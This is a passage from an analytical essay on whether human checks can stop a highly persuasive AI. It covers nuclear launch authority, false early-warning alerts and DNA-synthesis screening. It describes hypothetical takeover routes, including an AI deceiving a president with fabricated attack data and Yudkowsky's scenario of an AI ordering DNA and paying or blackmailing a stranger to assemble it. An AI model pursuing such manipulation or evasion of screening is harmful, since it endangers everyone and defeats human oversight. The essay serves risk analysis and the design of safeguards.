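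In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated Hofling's experiment under conditions closer to normal hospital practice. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Both samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 77 to almost 100 percent for Hofling's nurses and about 1 to 35 percent for Rank and Jacobson's.

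Because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from consulting colleagues. Simply adding a second person who could refuse would not explain so large a drop. If two of Hofling's nurses had decided independently and both had needed to agree, they would still have complied 91 percent of the time, so the new conditions must have made each nurse much less likely to comply. For a weapons gatekeeper, the equivalent conditions would be knowing what a proper order looks like and having time to ask someone.

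Having colleagues in the room is not enough protection by itself. In a 2020 simulation, also described by Simply Psychology, 48 medical teams treated a child whose heart had stopped, and an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when members challenged each other poorly and when the senior doctor behaved more hierarchically. Any member could have objected, but they were all listening to the same person, who outranked them, in an emergency.

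### If the AI can persuade anyone

People who think a two-person rule would be useless against a superintelligence usually argue that it would simply persuade both people. In the formula, this means that *p* is close to 1. If so, extra people do add almost nothing, even when they decide independently:

| Chance that each person complies | Two people | Five people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
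| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Reporting doesn't help either if the AI almost never fails, because almost nobody is left to report it. But an AI could be better at persuasion than any human and still not succeed often enough for this argument to hold. An AI that could talk half of all trained gatekeepers into an unauthorised act would be extremely persuasive, yet if five people had to agree independently, they would still stop it about 97 percent of the time. To have an even chance against ten, it would need about a 93 percent chance of persuading each one.

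Uncertainty about the AI's ability also makes the gatekeepers' failures correlated. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a future AI could persuade anyone, and that otherwise it would persuade one gatekeeper in a hundred. They should put the risk at 10.9 percent with one gatekeeper and 10.0 percent with two. Adding more gatekeepers barely lowers the risk further, because an AI that can persuade anyone would persuade all of them. Someone who thinks the chance of such an AI is one in a thousand would put the risk at 1.1 percent with one gatekeeper and 0.11 percent with two. These two people could agree on every detail of the procedure and still disagree about whether the second gatekeeper is worth having.

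The details of the procedure can still change both numbers. If the AI can message both gatekeepers, its skill affects both in the same way. If the second gatekeeper gets no messages from the AI and checks each request against information the AI doesn't control, the AI has to corrupt that information or persuade the second gatekeeper through the first, who is only as persuasive as a human. The arrangement works badly if the first gatekeeper is the second one's boss, since half of the medical teams followed a senior doctor's wrong order with no AI involved.

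## Who would have to be persuaded to use a nuclear weapon

In the United States, a two-person rule covers the crews who launch nuclear weapons but not the president who orders the launch. An AI trying to start a nuclear war would therefore face very different obstacles depending on whom it tried to persuade. It might also mislead people about what is happening, without trying to change their loyalties.

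### The American launch process

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, pieced the process together for the Federation of American Scientists from public documents and interviews with former officials. If the military detected an apparent missile attack, the United States would go through five steps before firing back:

| Step | Who takes part | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Teams at two military commands | Whether the sensors show a real attack |
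| Advice | The defence secretary, the country's top military officer, the head of US Strategic Command and others, if available | What is happening and what the options are |
| Decision | The president alone | Whatever the president thinks relevant |
| Authentication | Officers at a command centre, probably the Pentagon's | That the order comes from the president and is legal |
| Execution | Two officers in each missile crew, or four people on a submarine | That the order is authentic |

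The warning teams do most of the factual checking. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and ground radars can detect the missile about ten minutes after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the assessment draws on two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar. A fault that produces a false reading in one is unlikely to produce one in the other. But under time pressure, the president might decide before any radar data arrives.

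A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes. The Congressional Research Service's earlier primer on command and control, *Defense Primer* (2024), cites analysts who estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose a response. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

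Once the president has decided to launch, most of the remaining checks are meant to confirm who gave the order. The president uses a code on a card to prove their identity to the command centre, which could send out a coded order within about a minute. Crews then compare it with codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the order and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall them after launch.

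### Many people check the order, but one person gives it

Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. Both members of a crew must turn their keys for the crew to "vote" for a launch, and votes from two crews are enough to launch the missiles. The missiles would therefore still fire if three crews refused a genuine order. If each officer independently had a 25 percent chance of refusing, any one crew would vote to launch about 56 percent of the time, but the squadron would launch about 88 percent of the time.

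By design, the procedure stops a rogue officer from launching alone and a few reluctant officers from preventing a launch. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement. The military must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever launch without one. Crew members who stopped to consider whether an order was wise would make it less certain that the order would be carried out.

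Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker would also know almost nothing about why an order had been issued, or even whether the country was under attack. The law obliges them to disobey an illegal order, but they have no basis for recognising one, so they have to trust that their superiors have done their jobs.

Those superiors, at the command centre and Strategic Command, are the only people after the president who know enough to object. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, he would want to know why they were having the conversation. There would be time to ask if no attack were under way. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

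Senior officials have occasionally tried to add a check. In 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, asked to be told of any such order near the end of Donald Trump's first term. But officers were not obliged to follow either instruction, and neither man had the authority to stop a lawful order.

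Less is public about other countries. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Russia says that its "highest military and political leadership" exercises strict oversight, which leaves unclear how many people have to agree.

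### Proposals for a second decision-maker

In July 2025 the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), a meeting in Chicago of about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts, asked every nuclear-armed state to ensure that at least two people take part in "any decision about the use of nuclear force".

A second assembly met at the Vatican in July 2026. Its more than 200 participants included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, but it doesn't repeat the call for two people. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and for nuclear states to review how vulnerable their forces are to "unauthorized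 control or manipulation by AI".

Knight-Boyle thinks general proposals for two-person control are flawed. They would give an official a veto over the commander-in-chief, which is probably unconstitutional. The usual candidate is the defence secretary, who may be a weak check because the president appoints them. The two might also disagree, or one might be dead or out of reach. If each had a 5 percent chance of being unreachable during a surprise attack, requiring both would raise the chance that the country couldn't respond from 5 to about 10 percent.

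Some proposals avoid part of this problem by exempting retaliation. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the defence secretary to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Officials would then have to decide whether an attack was under way, possibly within minutes. A false warning could also remove both checks when the president most needed them.

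A second decision-maker would help most if an AI had persuaded only one leader, and much less if both leaders believed the same false report, because they would then be likely to make the same decision. To protect against false information, the second person would need separate sources and enough time to use them.

### Persuading the crews

Persuading a missile crew would not be enough for an AI to cause an unauthorised launch, because the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads arrive with the launch order. Even if every officer in a squadron wanted to fire, they could not do so without the codes. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the United States has used locking systems against unauthorised use since the 1960s. Knight-Boyle considers the chance of a launch without a presidential order extremely low.

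This route therefore fails mainly because the people being persuaded can't use the weapon. That is much more reassuring than a claim that trained officers can't be persuaded, because it would hold even against an AI that could convince anyone. But it applies only to countries with comparable locks, and only as long as the AI can't get the codes.

### Persuading a leader

A president or party chairman can give an order that passes every check on its origin. An AI trying to persuade such a leader would have few to choose from, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons. It would also compete with advisers, family members and foreign governments for the leader's attention.

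AI Frontiers argues that leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, because people who reach the top of politics are confident in themselves. This is plausible, but a skilled persuader would try to change the leader's judgement rather than ask them to ignore it. The leader also might not know the argument came from an AI. A trusted adviser who had spent the previous week discussing the crisis with a chatbot could present it in a briefing.

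Persuasion would be most dangerous in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he wasn't very worried about a president suddenly ordering a strike in peacetime, but that there was little protection against a president who behaved erratically during a war. A wartime strike is also easier to defend legally. In Weaver's example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. The president would have to show that the strike would save them, and a persuasive but wrong analysis could appear to show this.

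Simulations give some reason to worry about the advice AI models would give in a crisis. AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. No government has put a model in that position, so the figure is weak evidence of how a war would begin. It does suggest that advisers who used similar models might all give a leader the same aggressive recommendation. The study didn't measure whether a human leader would accept it.

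### Corrupting the picture

An AI could also try to give honest people a false reason to launch, for example by making a nonexistent attack look real. The warning teams would report what they saw, the advisers would explain the options, and the president might choose to retaliate. The president's order would be authentic, so the crews would be right to obey it, and a nuclear war could start without anyone breaking the rules.

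A launch caused by deceiving the president about an attack would not require anyone who handles the order to be disloyal, because most of the checks concern the order rather than the facts behind it. Once the president believes in the attack, a more loyal or better-trained crew is more likely to carry out the mistaken launch. Protection has to come from the people and instruments that establish whether an attack is happening.

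How convincing an alert is depends partly on what people already believe. Let *a* be the chance that a real attack begins on a given day, and *f* the chance that the sensors raise a false alarm on a day without one. If the sensors always detect a real attack, the chance that an alert is real is

*a* / (*a* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose false alarms occur on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alert is only about 1 percent likely to be real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, the same alert is about 91 percent likely to be real. An AI could therefore make an ordinary sensor fault much more dangerous by convincing leaders beforehand that an enemy was about to strike.

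Independent sensors are a strong defence. If a second kind of sensor also gave false alarms on one day in 10,000, both would give false alarms on the same day by chance only about once in 100 million days. An alert from both would be about 99 percent likely to be real, even on a quiet day. But if one in every hundred of the first system's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second, that figure would drop to about 50 percent. Using the same AI model to interpret data from both systems could create such a cause, even if the satellites and radars had nothing in common.

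False information might also enter at points further from the sensors. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary could forge video of a leader's statement or use language models to write targeted disinformation. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is also concerned about errors that involve no deception. An AI used for ordinary intelligence work could influence an assessment that later reaches the president, who might not know that AI had contributed to it.

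Leaders have already fallen for synthetic media in less serious matters. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Sharing a fake image takes much less conviction than ordering a nuclear strike, and a leader considering a strike would have intelligence agencies to consult. A fake image is more dangerous if it arrives during a crisis and seems to confirm what those agencies already suspect.

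A false alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows the value of independent information and how slow a correction can be. An employee of the state's emergency agency pressed the wrong button, and residents received a message that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message posed little risk of a launch because the military confirmed that it had detected no missile. But the agency took 18 minutes to correct the alert by email and 38 minutes by text message, both longer than the time the president would have to make a decision.

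Biased decision support is harder to notice than a false alarm. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes how algorithms could draw up a menu of responses for a president with only minutes to choose. Even if every fact on the menu were true, it could push the president towards a launch by leaving out the option of waiting or overstating what a strike would achieve. The president would still make the final choice, and might feel fully in control of it.

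### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known real case came in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had perhaps 20 minutes before the missiles would have exploded. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that he thought a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, since five missiles could do little to prevent Soviet retaliation. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) adds that he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. He decided the alarm was false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on unusual clouds for missiles.

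The small size of the reported attack was strong evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose that the tension of 1983 had made any alert 91 percent likely to be real, or odds of about ten to one. If only 1 percent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds would fall by a factor of 50. The chance that the attack was real would then be about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a general idea of what an enemy would do can outweigh a machine's high-confidence warning.

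Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. Strict obedience helps prevent an officer from launching without an order, but here it would have sent a false report up the chain of command. Brookings suggests that a different officer could have interpreted the same warning of five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, which is a good reason not to treat the case as proof that a human on duty will catch a mistake.

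It is also unclear how close the world came to war. Petrov would not have ordered a launch himself, and the officials above him might also have doubted the alarm. Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world from nuclear escalation, which is possible but assumes that nobody else would have stopped it.

A deliberate deception would be harder to spot than a malfunction, because somebody who knew how Petrov had reasoned would make the false attack look large. The false attack would still have to appear on more than one kind of sensor and fit with other intelligence. An AI might find it easier to wait for a genuine malfunction and then discourage people from doubting it.

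True information can mislead too. In November 1983 Soviet intelligence watched NATO forces load warheads onto nuclear-capable aircraft during an exercise called Able Archer. The warheads were dummies, but the observers couldn't tell, and Soviet forces responded by preparing real ones. An American general, Leonard Perroots, realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to prepare theirs in response. An AI that controlled which reports reached each side could encourage this sort of misunderstanding without forging any.

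### Waiting for better evidence

A president doesn't have to launch on warning. If leaders wait, they will eventually learn that an attack was false because no missiles will arrive. American submarines could survive a first strike and retaliate later, and Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the country doesn't need to rely on launching while under attack. If the president waits and the attack is real, it could destroy the land-based missiles and kill a huge number of people before the president responds. Launching on warning would use the missiles before the enemy could destroy them, but it would not save those people.

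Former defence secretary William Perry and policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody could fire them within minutes of a false alarm. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

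Both objections are serious, but the argument for more time is stronger if AI makes convincing false information more common. Extra time would let warning teams compare more sources and let a leader speak to the other side. It would help less against an AI that could keep controlling the information from those sources.

Messmer argues that an AI system could also give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate by analysing sensor data faster than people can. The benefit depends on the system being accurate during a nuclear crisis, and there have been too few such crises to provide much training data.

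### What human control guarantees

Governments have mostly promised that machines won't make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Besides the 2024 US–China statement and the US law mentioned earlier, France, Britain and the United States said in a 2022 paper that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. In 2026 the United States told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions. According to Kimball, Russia told the conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear policy.

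These commitments are weak in several ways. Cortino and Murphy write that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. The US State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version left it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether China and the United States have taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the part of their statement that the service quotes doesn't mention AI.

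Even if every government kept these promises, an AI could still try to persuade or deceive the humans in control. The US law's provision on checking messages could help against forged orders. But neither these commitments nor the UN resolution of December 2025 limits what an AI may tell the person who decides, or requires that person to have a source of information that doesn't involve AI.

AI Frontiers makes a good case that no state will delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. Leaders guard their power, and authoritarian leaders guard it most closely. Militaries use AI mostly in support roles such as logistics. In combat they want it mainly to find moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none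 of which concerned nuclear decisions. Some work on AI for nuclear decisions could be secret, but the finding fits the leadership's wish to control military operations from Beijing.

The persuasion objection doesn't depend on delegation, however, because a leader who would never let a machine choose might still rely on one to describe the situation. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. Although this is far from letting AI order a launch, it brings AI close to the point at which people decide what is true.

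People have control in name only if they routinely accept what the system tells them. Shanahan and Kimball both warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, especially under stress, but neither gives a figure for how often it happens. In a drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, participants usually reversed their decision when a robot disagreed with them, but they had only glimpsed the images. Most of a president's advisers would have more information than that, though a warning officer with a few minutes to interpret an ambiguous signal might not.

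Human involvement has not always been an effective check in conventional warfare. In 2003 the American Patriot missile-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop. Messmer also cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had too little time to check its recommendations. Requiring a human to approve each decision would not have prevented either problem, because humans were already approving them.

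Some proposals go further than requiring human involvement. Kimball wants early-warning AI to remain physically disconnected from launch systems, and would forbid AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disconnecting the systems would prevent an AI from launching weapons in response to its own false warning, but not from showing that warning to a president. With disclosure, the president would at least know which parts of the briefing to question, provided that the officials who wrote it knew where their information came from. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US–China commitment while in government, thinks the main risk AI poses to nuclear weapons is false information entering the intelligence or command system.

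## Ordering DNA or proteins by mail

In the best-known story of an AI killing everyone without direct access to a weapon, the AI sends orders to ordinary companies, and an ordinary person combines what arrives in the post. The plan involves nothing that a government could lock up the way it can lock up a missile.

### The scenario

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, set out the story in a chapter of an academic book on global catastrophes. It relies on proteins, the chains of small molecules that do most of the work in living cells. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and DNA carries the instructions for making it. The AI goes through four steps:

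1. It learns to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes and work together.
2. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make biological molecules to order and ship them.
3. It finds someone online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones, ending with machines that can copy themselves.

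Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week from the moment the AI solved the protein problem.

He told the story again in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. This time the AI bribes or persuades someone "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI". The resulting machines multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. But predicting the shape of a given protein is a different task from designing new ones that assemble themselves into a factory, so AlphaFold 2's success addresses only one possible objection.

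Elsewhere in the same list, Yudkowsky describes an AI that can pay a human to put the ingredients together as a separate danger from one that can treat people as "manipulable machinery". Paying someone takes money and perhaps a cover story, while manipulating people in that way takes extraordinary skill. The mail-order story therefore doesn't depend on the kind of persuasion the AI-box experiments were meant to demonstrate.

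Neither version includes a supplier who checks the order and refuses it. The omission was more natural in 2008, two years before the US government first issued guidance on checking DNA orders.

### A lower bound, not a prediction

Yudkowsky calls the story his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone. He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well, because a human thought of the plan. In the 2008 chapter he pointed out that an AI thinking a million times faster than a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week, and might well find a better plan. He compared the AI to a hacker who combines several minor flaws to take over a computer and tries another route when one is blocked.

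He still holds roughly this view. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, describes molecular machines as a best guess about what a superintelligence could build, but doesn't guarantee that the AI would start by building them. He and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on this guess, and the book's takeover story leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom.

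This answers people who attack the story as a far-fetched forecast. But a plan can serve as a lower bound only if it would work. If nobody could design such a machine without years of laboratory trials, for example, the story would establish no minimum. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would find some other plan, and he might be right, but the story can't be evidence for that.

A more ordinary version of the scenario replaces the hypothetical machine with a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It needs no new kind of technology, and suppliers and governments check orders with this version in mind. The AI deals with people in much the same way in both versions, so the rest of the argument about persuasion applies to either.

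### The person who receives the parcel

The person who receives the parcel is probably easier to recruit than anyone else in the AI catastrophe scenarios. Unlike a launch officer, they have no official duty to betray and no training in spotting manipulation. They may see nothing wrong with some vials and a page of instructions. The AI only has to convince them that a customer wants a simple job done.

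This makes a large difference in the earlier model, where an AI contacts strangers until one agrees to help or reports it. If one person in ten would take the job and one in a thousand would report it, the AI would find a helper first about 99 percent of the time, even if a single report ended the effort. In the earlier example, where only one person in a million would agree, it would succeed about 0.1 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the thousands of applications for odd jobs on RentAHuman suggest that people willing to run a harmless-looking errand aren't rare.

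This makes the mail-order story the strongest form of the argument that an AI could succeed by persuading any one person. Public warnings might make some people more careful about strange parcels, but the AI needs only one person to help, and it is hard to imagine the warnings working on everyone.

This makes the story depend much more on the AI's design, because whatever arrives has to work in the hands of a recipient with no expertise. Whether it could is a question about laboratory work rather than persuasion.

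An amateur recipient is also a less plausible customer, because someone without a laboratory has no obvious reason to receive specialised biological material. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes guidance that covers recipients as well as buyers. When DNA contains a "sequence of concern", meaning a stretch linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the guidance asks for a check that each recipient, including the end user, is legitimate, and for a record of each transfer. University biologists would pass such a check more easily, but they tend to be harder to fool, because they know more about what is in the vials and work among colleagues and safety staff.

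### What stands between an order and a delivery

Suppliers make two main checks. They use sequence screening to find out whether the ordered DNA is dangerous, and customer screening to find out who the buyer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes the usual process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with known biological risks. If it finds a sequence of concern, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

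Including payment and delivery, an order has to get past six points at which someone or something could stop it:

| Check | Who decides | What the decision rests on | Would persuasion or deception matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and identity | The supplier's sales staff and the payment company | Name, account details and funds | Deception could; persuasion hardly |
| Sequence screening | Software, using criteria that experts chose | The ordered sequence | Neither |
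| Customer screening | The supplier's compliance staff | The buyer's identity, institution and stated purpose | Mainly deception |
| Expert review of a flagged order | A specialist, who may consult colleagues | The sequence, the customer's record and the explanation given | Both |
| Delivery | The carrier and whoever accepts parcels at the address | Address, labels and paperwork | Deception a little; persuasion hardly |
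| Recipient | The person who opens the parcel | The contents and any instructions | Both, and so could payment or threats |

The persuasion objection is weakest against sequence screening. The software compares the ordered sequence with others, and nothing the customer writes in an email changes the result, so even an AI that could persuade anyone of anything would gain no advantage at this step. An AI that was also a brilliant biologist might evade screening, but that would depend on whether its skill at design exceeded the experts' skill at detection.

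Persuasion has more scope once a specialist reviews a flagged order. Legitimate scientists do order sequences of concern, for purposes such as vaccine research, and a false but plausible explanation could make a bad order look like one of theirs. But the reviewer is in a much better position than a president who has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning. They can call the institution on a number they looked up themselves, ask a colleague, or leave the order until next week. If they refuse a legitimate customer by mistake, the company loses a sale and a scientist loses some time.

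A supplier can require documents however persuasive the customer is, make two people approve a flagged order, and keep records that let an auditor find a mistake later. The reviewer then doesn't have to rely on strength of character to resist an AI. These institutional safeguards would work the same way whether the customer was an AI, a terrorist or a confused student.

Lawyer Ashwin Ram, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), calls the suppliers "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". This is about right for the mail-order scenario, because after the supplier ships, the carrier knows little about the contents and the recipient may know nothing.

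### Coverage, cost and errors

Most companies that sell synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to both kinds of screening, according to Stewart in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Membership is voluntary. Hopkins (2026) explains in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the consortium gave its members common standards for what counts as a match, when to escalate an order and what records to keep. Gammack thinks the arrangement is useful but calls it largely "an honor system", in which one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

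That complaint closely parallels the argument about gatekeepers. An AI has to get past screening only if every supplier screens, so as long as some don't, their behaviour matters more than how strict the best suppliers are. A government would therefore probably gain more by extending basic checks to every supplier than by making the careful ones stricter.

Gammack says that screening is costly for suppliers to run, delays some orders and occasionally makes them turn away business that a less careful competitor may then take. Much of the expense comes from false positives, which are harmless orders that the software flags. Stewart reports that typical screening produces many of them and that each needs expensive human review.

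Some false positives are unavoidable because malicious orders are rare. Suppose that one order in a million is malicious, and that the software flags 99 percent of malicious orders and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it would flag about 10,000, of which one would be malicious. If each review took an hour, the work would occupy five or six people for a year. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of flagged orders to about 1,000, but reviewers would still spend nearly all their time approving harmless ones.

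This is where I'd expect a human check to weaken.

Reviewers who have approved thousands of harmless orders may start to assume that the next one is harmless too, which makes a reasonable-sounding explanation more likely to persuade them. Better software would help partly by giving reviewers fewer orders to check, so that they are less likely to get bored.

How a supplier combines its checks also matters. Suppose sequence screening misses 10 percent of malicious orders, and a reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of those it flags. If the supplier looks into customers only after a flag, 19 percent of malicious orders get through: the 10 percent screening misses and the 9 percent the reviewer approves. If the supplier also verifies every customer at the start, and that check independently stops 90 percent of malicious buyers, the figure falls to 1.9 percent.

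This result depends on the checks being independent. If every false identity that passed the first check also satisfied the reviewer, 10 percent of malicious orders would get through. The same common-cause failure weakens a two-person rule, and the remedy is similar. The reviewer needs some information that didn't come from the customer.

As with gatekeepers, reporting matters because it can stop an AI that would otherwise keep trying. A supplier that reports a suspicious order, rather than just canceling it, protects everyone else as well as itself.

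None of these percentages describes a real supplier. However, Stewart cites an encouraging study in which researchers challenged screening software. It suggested that updates could enable the software to catch most of the dangerous sequences that current AI tools had disguised. Stewart considers it an open question whether defenders can keep up as the design tools improve.

### The American rules

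Screening began as a private initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built a virus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. Hopkins writes that in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point where customers order synthetic DNA and suppliers deliver it. The government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

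In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. From April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new framework. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, so the rule would cover most of them. Suppliers could still choose their own screening software, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

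In May 2025, President Trump issued an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes. The deadline passed with no new policy. A stricter stage of the old framework, due on 13 October 2026, would have required suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Wholly new molecules, like those in Yudkowsky's story, would call for this sort of standard. Eleven days before that stage was due, Ram pointed out that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance.

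The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main duties:

- Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
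- Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years.
- The screening tools' operators must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns that they can't resolve.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

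A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Several of these duties make persuasion less useful. If a flagged order goes straight to the authorities, a deceived employee is no longer the only person who knows about it. A benchtop machine that requires authorisation won't run without it, however good the reason given for an exception. Because NIST will test the screening tools itself, a supplier can't satisfy the rule just by promising that its checks are good.

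The policy's weak point is that it binds only people who take federal money, and the stranger in the mail-order story probably doesn't. That stranger would face the same checks only if the supplier applied them to everyone. Many suppliers may do so because running two systems is a nuisance, but NTI notes that nothing requires it. Under the policy, officials should encourage suppliers to screen all orders, but it doesn't specify how.

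*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), relaying coverage in the journal Science, reports that biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening was necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her point bears on the last premise of the persuasion argument, that nobody stops the catastrophe in time, because a country that can contain an outbreak depends less on screening to catch every dangerous order.

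### Bills, a letter and other countries

Congress could close the gap in scope by legally requiring every supplier to screen. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the commerce secretary to require companies to screen orders and customers, and would create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

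Neither bill had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It wants the merged law to cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers, and to give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. A law would be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later president can revise.

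Support for a law is unusually broad. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a group of life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called on 3 June 2026 for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation. They have a commercial reason, because a law would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks, but that doesn't weaken the argument for it. Gammack credits California with acting through its own bill, Assembly Bill 1864, but warns that separate state rules would be hard to administer.

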